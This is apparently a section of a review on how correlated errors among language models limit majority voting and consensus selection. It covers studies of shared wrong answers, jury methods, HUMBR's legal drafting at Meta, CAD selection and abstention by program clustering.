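Two models can give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss without copying each other. Suppose that whenever either model is wrong, it picks the same particular wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. The models then match on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the questions they both miss. When one model tends to pick a particular wrong answer to a question, other models usually tend to pick it too.

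Some pairs of models make almost all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. When these two models agree, the second model's answer adds almost no evidence that the first is right.

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a pair's match rate from the two models' characteristics. Sharing a developer is associated with a match rate 2 percentage points higher on HELM and 7 points higher on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture is associated with another 8 points. Higher accuracy is also associated with a higher match rate, especially on HELM. For two models from different developers, the predicted match rate on HELM is 52% if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy and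 74% if both are one above. The corresponding rates on Hugging Face are 39% and 45%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again departed from the human ratings in more similar ways.

The link between accuracy and matching mistakes may come partly from the questions rather than the models. Suppose 2% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and all models give the truly correct answer to those questions. If two weak models both miss the same 20% of questions, the faulty keys account for a tenth of their shared misses. If two strong models both miss the same 5%, the faulty keys account for 40%. Even if their other wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, the match rate would be 40% for the weak pair and 60% for the strong pair.

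### Failing on the same questions

The match rate doesn't show how often models are wrong on the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this for nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it disagreed with most of them.

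The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 pairs, all nine chose the same wrong label. If each model had picked independently and with equal probability between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched in only 1 of 256 cases.

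Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

If every model is wrong, no vote can return a right answer. Chen (2026) uses this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to show that the accuracy of any system that returns one of its members' answers can't exceed 1 minus the share of questions that all members miss. Chen also proves that pairwise error correlations don't determine this share.

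Pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of yes-or-no questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest, with these errors split equally among the models. In the second case, none is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest, with each pair equally common. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise correlation is 0, but a majority vote is right 75% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second. The ceiling, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, is also a poor guide to the vote's accuracy, since it is 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

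Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Some of this shared failure probably comes from the grading. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, sampled Qwen3-235B twelve times per problem and got at least one right answer on all but seven of the full 500. That model therefore solved at least ten of the 17 problems. Chen's grading program may have rejected right answers written in an unexpected form.

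Question format also affects the ceiling. When Chen removed the options from the GPQA science questions, all the models were wrong on 12.7% of them. With four options, at least one of 67 models will usually pick the right letter by luck. Multiple choice can therefore make the ceiling look higher than the models' knowledge justifies. It also makes wrong answers more likely to match.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

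*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to HUMBR's field. It tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option questions written by law students and a legal team and reviewed by experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This 87% is probably not comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, its chance level is well above a third. Two models that each pick at random from three wrong options average 67% on this measure, because even when they differ, the most popular option gets half the votes. For five failing models, the chance level is 56%. 87% is still clearly above chance, but by less than a comparison with one third would suggest.

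A vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. The vote beat eleven of the models but did worse than the other four, the best of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

If each model had been right 74.6% of the time and their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore explain why the vote was right only 84.3% of the time. It scored below Gemini partly because the weakest models, which were right 58% of the time, counted as much as the strongest.

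At least one model was right on 300 of the 305 questions, but the majority vote was right on only 257, so a right answer was present but lost 43 times. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule can recover such answers. The failure of a plain majority vote doesn't establish that, since a rule that estimated each model's accuracy might have given Gemini more weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports discouraging results for one such rule, though. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates accuracies from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on one dataset, where a simple majority scored 72.0%, and beat the majority by 0.8 points on another.

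Some shared failures had causes other than misconceptions. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. One question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A firm that wanted to know how often models share misconceptions about the law would have to remove such questions first.

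### Polling on questions with no easy check

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from polling, used only yes-or-no questions. They mention five benchmarks in the abstract, but their methods and results cover four: BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense), the yes-or-no questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and forecasts of events that happened after the models' training. Five open models answered each question 25 times, but the paper reports no Com2Sense results for the smallest model.

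The researchers compared a majority vote with four other rules. One takes the most confident answer. Two weight each vote, one by the model's stated confidence and the other by how popular the model expects the answer to be. The last picks the surprisingly popular answer, as Prelec and colleagues' rule does. The results for GPT-OSS-120B are typical.

| | One answer | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
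|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (100 questions) | 80% | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| Forecasts (100) | 49% | 45% | 47% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (35) | 12% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Com2Sense (100) | 65% | 41% | 41% | 46% |

With so few questions, the margin of error on the combined answers is about 10 points either way, so the gains on BoolQ could easily be due to chance. Each of the other three rows also needs careful interpretation.

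On the forecasts, every model was right about half the time. Voting can't supply information that every model lacks, so this result would be the same whether or not the models made the same mistakes.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the five open models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, so they usually preferred the false answer. The exam's compilers had kept questions that leading models failed, which, with only two possible answers, means those models had preferred the false one too. This is good evidence that mistakes carry over from one group of models to another, but the rate on questions selected this way is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary ones.

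The drop on Com2Sense, from 65% accuracy for single answers to 41% for the majority vote, looks too large to be real. It would require the right answer to have received at least 40% of the votes, on average, on the questions where the majority was wrong. With 25 votes per question, results that close would often change in a second run. Yet a different sampling temperature changed the winning answer on only 1.5% of the Com2Sense questions. The two accuracy figures may have come from sets of answers that were collected or scored differently.

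Confidence didn't help because the models were often confident when wrong, and their stated confidence followed the expected vote about as closely as it followed the truth. They predicted one another's votes better than they judged whether an answer was correct. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, but no better than chance on the other sets. The 80% is less striking than it seems because, on questions selected as that exam's were, the opposite of almost any rule's answer would usually be right.

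Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so wrong votes can't be split among different answers, and the right answer needs more than half of the votes. In this important respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

Their results on mathematics are therefore more informative about dispersal. When several models missed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. These problems are not multiple choice, so chance would produce almost no matches. Mistakes in mathematics can evidently be systematic too, for example when several models overlook the same condition.

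The researchers also tried questions with no right answer. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected from how frequently each picks each letter, and 1 if they always agree. Several pairs scored clearly above 0, and the highest reached 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on 51% of the strings instead of 25%.

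Shared knowledge can't explain this, since there was nothing to know, but a simple shared habit might, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string. The result matters for consensus selection because it shows that models can guess alike. C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses depends on people who don't know the truth telling different stories, but language models may give the same wrong answer even when they haven't learned the same falsehood.

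### Panels that did better

Liu reports much better results. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each problem, and a "jury" of other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered the problem once without seeing the candidates. The method then chose the candidate that matched the most jurors' answers, breaking ties in favor of Qwen's most frequent answer. Liu compares this method with a plain vote among Qwen's twelve candidates and with an oracle, which gives the upper limit by using the answer key to pick a correct candidate whenever there is one.

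The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which Liu let all four models answer directly and recorded how often they all agreed.

| | Vote among Qwen's candidates | Jury's choice | Oracle | All four models agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 33% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 85% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 53% | 7.5% |
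| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 13% | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 48% | 30% |

The jury improved on Qwen's own vote in every row, though the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. On AIME 2024, it picked a correct candidate whenever there was one, but the 20-point gain amounts to only six of the 30 problems.

The last two rows may be unreliable. Chen measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone at 85% on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, but Liu's four models, which included it, together scored only 46%. This large gap suggests that the models weren't given the options or that the grader marked many right answers wrong. Liu also found on inspection that two of the six unanimous "errors" on GPQA were correct answers in a different form.

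The other four were real, and they show how separately trained models reach the same wrong answer. In one, all four models correctly calculated an enthalpy of formation of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. In another, all four models attributed an absorption line to the best-known source of such lines, which was not the intended one. The models had learned the same textbook conventions and applied them where they didn't fit.

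Some of the jury's advantage comes from adding stronger models. On AIME 2024, the four models voting directly scored 70%. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with panels that sampled one model repeatedly and had the same average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12 to 17 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, they scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.6 points higher.

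A model can also learn from other models' consensus. Liu trained a small Qwen model on its own solutions, keeping only those that matched the consensus of three other models. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points. Selecting solutions with the answer key instead raised the score by 5.5 points, and selecting them by the model's own majority answer raised it by 1.5. Khanbayov and Kurban's vision model got worse after training on its own majority answers. Using other models' consensus probably helped by filtering out some of the mistakes that the small model repeated, but Liu ran each version only once. For a larger model, the other models' consensus and the model's own majority worked about equally well.

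In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) formed teams from 15 models released in 2023 and 2024. They split 40 answers per question evenly among a team's members and took a vote. They compared the result with a harder baseline, 40 answers from the team's single best member, which a user without an answer key could not have identified. The test covered 11 tasks, mostly multiple choice.

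| | Well-matched strong teams (586) | Random teams (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy compared with the best member | +1.3% | +0.2% |
| Teams that beat their best member | 92% | 66% |
| Change in accuracy compared with the median member | +3.7% | +7.7% |
| Teams better than their best member at telling right answers from wrong ones | 92% | 8% |

The changes are relative, so a 1.3% improvement would be a gain of about one percentage point for a team whose best member scored 75%. The improvement is small but consistent.

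The last row shows how well disagreement identifies errors. In a random team, weak members often dissent from correct answers, so disagreement predicts errors less reliably than it does for one good model. A firm that adds cheap, weak models to a panel could therefore keep its accuracy but send many more correct answers to people for checking.

### Why some panels win and others lose

The papers use different comparisons, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Liu compares the jury with repeated samples from one model, which was not the strongest available. Manrique and colleagues compare the vote with the best of 15 models. It helps to compare the vote with both the typical jury member and the best one.

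| | Members | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% on average | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, nine judges | 67.5% on average | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Python programs, Liu's four models | 81.1% to 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.3% |

A vote among different models usually beats the typical member. It beats the best member only when the members are about equally good, as in the well-matched teams of Till and colleagues, and then only slightly. Liu also notes that the jury does not beat its strongest member when the members' strengths are very unequal. The choice of panel therefore explains much of the apparent conflict. If the best model for a task is known, it is usually better to use it alone, but otherwise a vote gives some protection against picking a bad one.

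Error correlation does not explain why the jury did well and the nine judges did not, because the jury's errors were more correlated. The correlation between models from different families averaged 0.47 in Liu's tests and 0.39 among the nine judges. By the usual formula, the jury's four members were equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes.

The formula counts only whether each model is right or wrong, and leaves out where the wrong answers go. Liu includes this in a formula for the rate at which M models all give the same wrong answer:

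rate = s^M × (probability that all M models are wrong).

Models with the same accuracy and error correlation can differ widely in how often they all give the same wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47. Under the Beta distribution that Fang and colleagues also use, all four are wrong on 11% of questions. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the answer that other models also tend to give when they are wrong. If s is 0.9, as it might be for a question with one tempting option, all four give the same wrong answer 7.5% of the time. If s is 0.5, they do so 0.7% of the time. A developer who measured only accuracy and correlation would miss this tenfold difference.

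Liu refined this formula to allow for several common wrong answers, and the refined version predicted the vote's accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average over seven tests. It was less accurate on the hardest mathematics, where it predicted 53% for AIME 2025 and the panel scored 43%. A user needs an answer key to measure the formula's inputs, so it can predict a panel's accuracy only on questions like those already checked.

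Task type probably matters for the same reason. On the two AIME sets, the panel was often wrong overall, but its wrong answers varied so much that all 16 unanimous answers were right. Sixteen cases can't rule out an error rate of up to about 17%, however, and unanimous answers to mathematics problems aren't reliable in general. On OlympiadBench, one in 13 was wrong, not much better than the nine judges' one in 11.

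### How much it helps to mix developers

Drawing a panel from several developers should make its errors less correlated, but the measured benefit is small. Among the nine judges, the average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Chen found corresponding correlations of 0.53 and 0.46 on a mixed test, and 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. In Liu's data, panels from different families were less correlated on average than a panel of Qwen models, but this was true on only two of the five individual tests. On Colombian law, the strongest models gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet's.

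Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation buys so little. They study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is their error correlation, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the rate at which both models would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, and the remaining term is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.25. Both then accept 14.3% of false claims. Halving the correlation lowers this to 11.6%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 5.4%. Choosing a more accurate second model therefore usually reduces shared errors more than choosing a less similar one.

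Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. They compared model families mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Probes measure internal states, so the effect on the models' written answers could differ.

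The same paper offers a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "A is less than B" and "A is greater than B". If two models each accept both claims, they have certainly accepted the same false one. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method can't find the remaining errors, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A firm could still use it as an inexpensive check, but finding no contradictions wouldn't show that the models share no errors.

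HUMBR's theorem sets the correlation between different models to 0, but the measured average correlations between models from different developers range from 0.26, with one of the probes that Gorbett and colleagues used, to 0.47 in Liu's tests. In Fang and colleagues' worked example, the failure probability was 0.0002 with independent models and 0.043 when all sixteen samples shared one error rate with a correlation of 0.5. Most of the measured correlations are much closer to 0.5 than to 0. However, they come from short answers and true-or-false judgements, and none of these studies measured how often different models invent the same clause in a long legal draft.

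### Shared inputs

Almost all of these tests gave the models only a question, so any shared error had to come from training or from the question itself. Deployed systems often give every model the same retrieved documents as well. If the records law once required two years and now requires five, and the search returns the old version, four careful models will all answer two years. Their agreement shows that they read the document correctly, but it is no evidence that the document is current. Even models with independent training would give the same false answer, so an error correlation measured without documents can badly understate the risk of shared errors. Giving the models documents from different sources would help, provided those sources did not copy from one another.

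## Tests on real tasks and in deployment: what better scores say about the assumptions

People who build systems rarely measure margins or error correlations. They usually report how much better the selected answer scores than a single answer. That improvement depends on accuracy, dispersal and shared errors together, so inferring anything about one of them takes further analysis.

### HUMBR on public benchmarks

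In their benchmark tests, Fang and colleagues drew eight candidates per question, half from Llama 3.3 70B and half from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They set the consensus threshold to zero, so HUMBR always answered. They compared HUMBR with a single answer, with an oracle, and with universal self-consistency, in which a language model reads the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the majority.

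TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether each answer was both true and informative. Fang and colleagues also took seven tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. Five involve interpreting contract clauses, and two involve applying legal rules.

| | TruthfulQA | LegalBench, interpretation | LegalBench, rule application |
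|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 69.5% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Consensus chosen by a model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| Oracle | 81.5% | 69.7% | 59.0% |

HUMBR beat both practical alternatives on every test. The pool came from two models, but the table has only one single-answer figure per test, so it doesn't show how the better model would have done alone.

HUMBR came within 1.2 points of the oracle on TruthfulQA, but this does not show that its selection is close to the best possible, as Fang and colleagues infer. Their oracle chose the candidate whose characters best matched the reference answer, which may not be one the judge would pass. If the reference is "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis", a false candidate that only drops the "not" matches it better than a true one that reads "No, studies have found no link". A selector given the judge's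 verdicts would score at least 81.5%, and perhaps much more.

Even if 81.5% were the true ceiling, the result would fit the theory poorly, because all eight candidates would have failed on 18.5% of the questions. If each candidate failed 30.5% of the time, like the single answer, and the candidates failed independently of one another across the questions, all eight would fail on fewer than one question in 10,000. So either the oracle missed many good answers, or the candidates often failed together.

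The judge agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 sampled questions, so it may have misjudged about 70 of the 817. That is more than HUMBR's lead of about 31 questions over the model-chosen consensus. The ranking may well be right, because most misjudgements probably affect both methods alike, but the gap of ten questions between HUMBR and the oracle is too small to interpret.

On the interpretation tasks, the oracle score counts the questions where at least one candidate exactly matched the correct label, so it is a true upper bound for any method that selects among those candidates. HUMBR chose the correct label on 54.2% of the questions. On another 15.5%, at least one candidate was correct, but HUMBR chose a wrong one. On the remaining 30.3%, all eight candidates were wrong.

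That last figure is surprisingly high. One of the tasks asks whether a clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Eight random guesses among three labels would include the right one 96% of the time. Some of the failures may come from answers that the grading program couldn't read as a label, but most probably occurred because the models kept giving the same wrong label. If so, the errors weren't dispersed, even though HUMBR beat a single answer by 19 points.

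Fang and colleagues credit HUMBR's lead here to its comparison of "reasoning paths", but the prompts they publish for such tasks ask for a one-word answer, which contains no reasoning. ROUGE-L is then 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't, and the embedding half of the score can change the winner only when the vote is close, so HUMBR is nearly a plurality vote. Its 15-point lead over the consensus chosen by a language model may mostly show that the model is bad at finding the majority among eight labels. They did not include a plain vote, which would have tested this.

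### Drafting legal interpretations at Meta

Meta uses HUMBR to draft interpretations of regulations for its engineering teams. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) each write four drafts, one at each temperature of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A higher temperature makes a model pick less probable words more often. HUMBR then chooses from the sixteen drafts, with the consensus threshold at 0.8. A legal expert sees the chosen draft beside the source text, corrects it and signs it off.

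Fang and colleagues vary the temperature to make each model's errors less correlated. This may help with slips that occur in a minority of drafts. But a model that misreads a statute will probably misread it at all four temperatures. In the polling experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, varying the temperature rarely changed the winning answer to common-sense questions.

Two legal experts compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred HUMBR's draft to one by a lawyer working without AI in 30 of 37 comparisons, and to the model-chosen consensus in 17 of 19. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 66% to 91%, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance.

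The comparison favoured clear cases because Fang and colleagues kept only those on which both experts agreed after checking each other's work. They don't say how many they dropped. If the experts had disagreed on another 37 cases, and each counted as half a win, HUMBR's win rate would fall from 81% to about 66%.

The experts also sorted the drafts by their failures.

| Verdict | Lawyers' drafts | HUMBR's drafts |
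|---|---|---|
| No failure | 28.0% | 44.5% |
| Misses key sections | 28.0% | 0.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Uncited references | 12.4% | 25.2% |
| Too long | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Other faults | 18.1% | 15.2% |

The largest difference, in missing sections, comes at least partly from the test format. Lawyers usually define a term once for a whole document, while HUMBR repeats the definition wherever it needs it. The experts saw isolated passages, so a lawyer's passage could seem to lack a definition that appeared elsewhere in the document. Excluding the drafts marked down for missing sections, 39% of the lawyers' drafts and 45% of HUMBR's had no failure, which reduces HUMBR's lead from 16.5 points to 6.

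Fang and colleagues say the system has to minimise information that isn't in the source text. HUMBR did worse than the lawyers by that standard, because uncited references were twice as common in its drafts. Many were numbers a model had calculated from the text. Such numbers may be right and even useful, but Fang and colleagues accept that they technically count as hallucinations. Agreement between models doesn't filter them out, since several models can easily do the same calculation.

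Direct contradictions were rarer in HUMBR's drafts than in the lawyers' (2.5% against 4.7%), but the numbers are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. The percentages fit a total of about 120 verdicts on HUMBR's drafts, in which case 2.5% would be three drafts.

HUMBR's failure bound was meant to keep failures below one in 10,000, but Fang and colleagues never compare this prediction with a measured failure rate. The 2.5% of drafts that contradicted the source is 250 times higher, but the two rates aren't comparable, because a failure in the theorem requires at least 80% of the sixteen candidates to be wrong, and the experts marked only the draft that HUMBR returned. Fang and colleagues also don't report how often HUMBR declined to answer, so their results don't show what the threshold contributed.

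The evaluation compared AI drafts with human drafts, before any review. In practice, a lawyer corrects the AI's draft. Fang and colleagues say that, in preliminary measurements, this process has cut the work from hours to minutes. They give no error rates for the corrected texts, which the engineers rely on.

### Designing three-dimensional parts

Computer-aided design offers a more direct way to measure agreement. A language model writes a program that describes a part, and software turns the program into a shape. In *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection*, Haag, Kaçan and colleagues (2026) compare the shapes instead of the programs. They place points on the surfaces of two shapes and average the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other surface. This average is called the Chamfer distance. Their rule returns the candidate with the smallest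 average Chamfer distance to the other candidates, so it is MBR selection applied to solid objects.

The first test used pools of six candidates from an earlier system, in which a vision-language model had judged the designs. The average distance from the correct shape was 0.0631 for a random candidate, 0.0627 for the judge's choice and 0.0610 for the most central candidate. Selection by agreement therefore worked better than the judge, though all three figures are close.

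With larger pools from GPT-OSS-20B, the rule gained little beyond about nine candidates, while the oracle kept improving. The oracle would improve even if the candidates shared a bias. If a darts player always aims too far left, the best of sixteen darts will still usually land closer to the bullseye than the best of four, but the dart nearest the middle of the cluster will be too far left however many the player throws.

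A shared bias would therefore explain why the gains levelled off, but so would errors that differ between candidates. A part has many features, and each candidate may get a different one wrong. The most central candidate then still has some errors of its own, just as the most central of several long drafts can contain an invented clause. Separating the two causes would require checking whether the selected parts tend to have the same faults as the rest of their pools. Haag and colleagues suggest building a new part from features that several candidates share, which would help only with faults that differ between candidates.

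Selection helped stronger models less. With fifteen candidates, it reduced the distance by 8% to 10% for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B, but by only 1% to 3% for Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger models still had room to improve, since their pools contained better candidates than the central ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, when the prompt gave measurements, the average distance was 0.0550 for a random candidate, 0.0546 for the selected one and 0.0408 for the oracle's choice. Selection closed only 3% of the gap between a random candidate and the oracle's choice, compared with about 31% for GPT-OSS-20B.

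The measure also doesn't account for absolute size, because the software rescales the shapes before comparing them. A bracket drawn at twice the requested size would match a correct one perfectly. For a manufacturer, this is as serious as leaving the number of years in a statute out of a similarity measure.

### Three other measures of agreement

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) is another rule for longer texts. It compares two texts by the single words, word pairs and three-word runs they share. It splits the pool into two groups wherever it finds a clean division, keeps the larger group and repeats, then returns the most central member of the group that remains. This should help when a hedged draft sits between two clear answers, since ModeX discards one side before it looks for the centre.

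On HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, ModeX raised a Qwen model's share of correct programs from 69.9% with one sample to 75.6% with sixteen. On 500 mathematics problems it raised accuracy from 71.0% to 78.0%. But picking the candidate that was most predictable under the model also scored 78.0%, without comparing candidates, so a gain of this size can't be evidence for a theory of agreement in particular. A separately trained scoring model reached 82.0% from sixteen candidates.

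In *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) turn each final answer into an embedding, average the embeddings and return the answer closest to the average. This gives the same choice as MBR selection with cosine similarity. The method helps when a right answer is written in several ways. In one physics example, six of ten samples gave the right formula, but each wrote it differently or added stray text, so an exact-match vote counted ten different answers.

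With Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 57.0% over five tests, compared with 51.6% for that vote, 53.8% for a single answer at temperature 0 and 79.6% for the oracle. With Llama 3.2 3B, it averaged 56.7%, below the 58.3% of a single answer. The method sampled answers at temperature 1, which made each one less reliable, and on a formal logic test selection didn't make up for the loss. So selection can beat a typical answer in its pool and still do worse than a single answer generated at temperature 0.

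Text recognition comes closest to the ideal conditions, because an image of a page normally has one correct transcription and many possible misreadings. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has several vision-language models transcribe the same image and counts the character changes needed to turn one transcription into another. If the models mostly agree, the system combines their outputs, giving more weight to those closest to the others. Otherwise it sends the image to a stronger model, which happened for 7.3% of inputs in one test.

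The test covered every group of three to five models from a set of 24. Groups of five beat their best member in 91% of cases and groups of three did so in 66%, though the average gain for groups of five was only 17.8 points on a scale of 1,000. The 42,504 groups of five overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than that many independent groups would. The result fits the idea that different models tend to make different transcription errors, but it doesn't measure how often two models misread a smudged digit in the same way.

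### What abstention costs

All of these scores depend mainly on which answer a system picks. A system can also decline to answer when agreement is low, which may lower its error rate far more. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, tests this on computer programs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 50 programs per task, and GPT-4o also wrote test inputs, without the expected outputs. The system ran every program on every input and grouped the programs whose outputs all matched. It returned a program from the largest group only if that group's share of the pool reached a threshold.

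The main test used 219 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Ravuri set aside seven that allow several correct outputs. According to the thesis, abstention cut the error rate of returned answers from about 65% to 2%, with the system answering 36.8% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 15.6%.

The 2% is probably a share of all tasks, not of returned answers. At the setting that allowed 1% error, the system solved 54 tasks, compared with 33 at the setting with no errors. At least one wrong answer must have passed at the 1% setting, and one wrong answer out of 55 is 1.8%, which is over the limit. The percentages make sense only if Ravuri divided the errors by all 212 tasks. In that case, three or four wrong answers passed at the 2% setting, along with 78 right ones, so the error rate among returned answers was about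 4% to 5%.

| Setting | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 108 | 104 | 0 |
| "2% error" | 78 | 3 or 4 | about 130 |
| "0% error" | 33 | 0 | 179 |

This is still a large improvement. In the table, the first threshold held back about 100 wrong answers and 30 right ones, which many users would consider a good trade. Removing the last three or four errors meant holding back another 45 right answers.

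The starting error rate of 65% is for a single program over all tasks, including the hardest. Choosing from the largest group without abstaining lowered it to about 50%. The rest of the improvement came from leaving tasks out, and the system would naturally leave out the ones on which a single program usually fails. The drop from 65% therefore doesn't mean the system repaired nearly all the wrong programs.

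Ravuri also chose the thresholds using the correct answers to the same tasks, which makes the results look better than they would on new tasks. Even without this advantage, 33 right answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%.

These results give some evidence about dispersal, which a plain accuracy score does not. At the 2% setting the threshold was about a third of the pool, and nearly all of the 104 wrong groups fell below it. By contrast, when GPT-4.1's vote on GPQA was wrong, one wrong answer usually took most of the votes. About half of the 104 failures were programs that used a valid method but ran too slowly, so they are weak evidence about hallucination. Most of the truly wrong programs still seem to have scattered. This won't hold for all programming tasks, since the programs that Valentin and colleagues tested often gave the same wrong output.

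In every error that passed, the programs had overlooked the same condition of the task or settled on the same wrong method. One HumanEval task, for example, asks for a list of integers sorted by the sum of their digits but doesn't explain how to treat negative numbers. The intended rule counts only the first digit as negative, so −12 has a sum of −1 + 2 = 1. Most programs interpreted the task differently. When Ravuri added a sentence stating the intended rule, the model solved the task with high agreement. Rewriting the other three HumanEval tasks with confident errors also worked. More sampling would not have corrected any of these errors, because the programs already agreed.

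This also limits the mathematical guarantee. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, the paper based on the thesis, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) give an exponential bound on "false acceptance". They calculate that with 100 programs, a group whose true share is 20 points below the threshold will pass by chance about once in a million tries. The figure depends on the threshold. At 57%, the strictest that Ravuri used on LiveCodeBench, their formula gives about 3 in 10,000. But the bound covers only errors in estimating a group's share. If 70% of the programs a model writes for a task share the same bug, that group will nearly always pass a threshold of 57%, and this isn't a false acceptance under the bound.

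### The same gain under different assumptions

If an oracle actually uses the answer key, its score distinguishes wrong choices made because the pool contained no right answer from those made when a right answer was available but not selected.

| | Right answer chosen | Right answer present but lost | No right answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMBR, LegalBench interpretation, 8 candidates | 54.2% | 15.5% | 30.3% |
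| Radial Consensus Score, Qwen2.5-3B, 10 candidates | 57.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Program clustering, all 219 tasks, 100 candidates | 49.3% | 17.4% | 33.3% |

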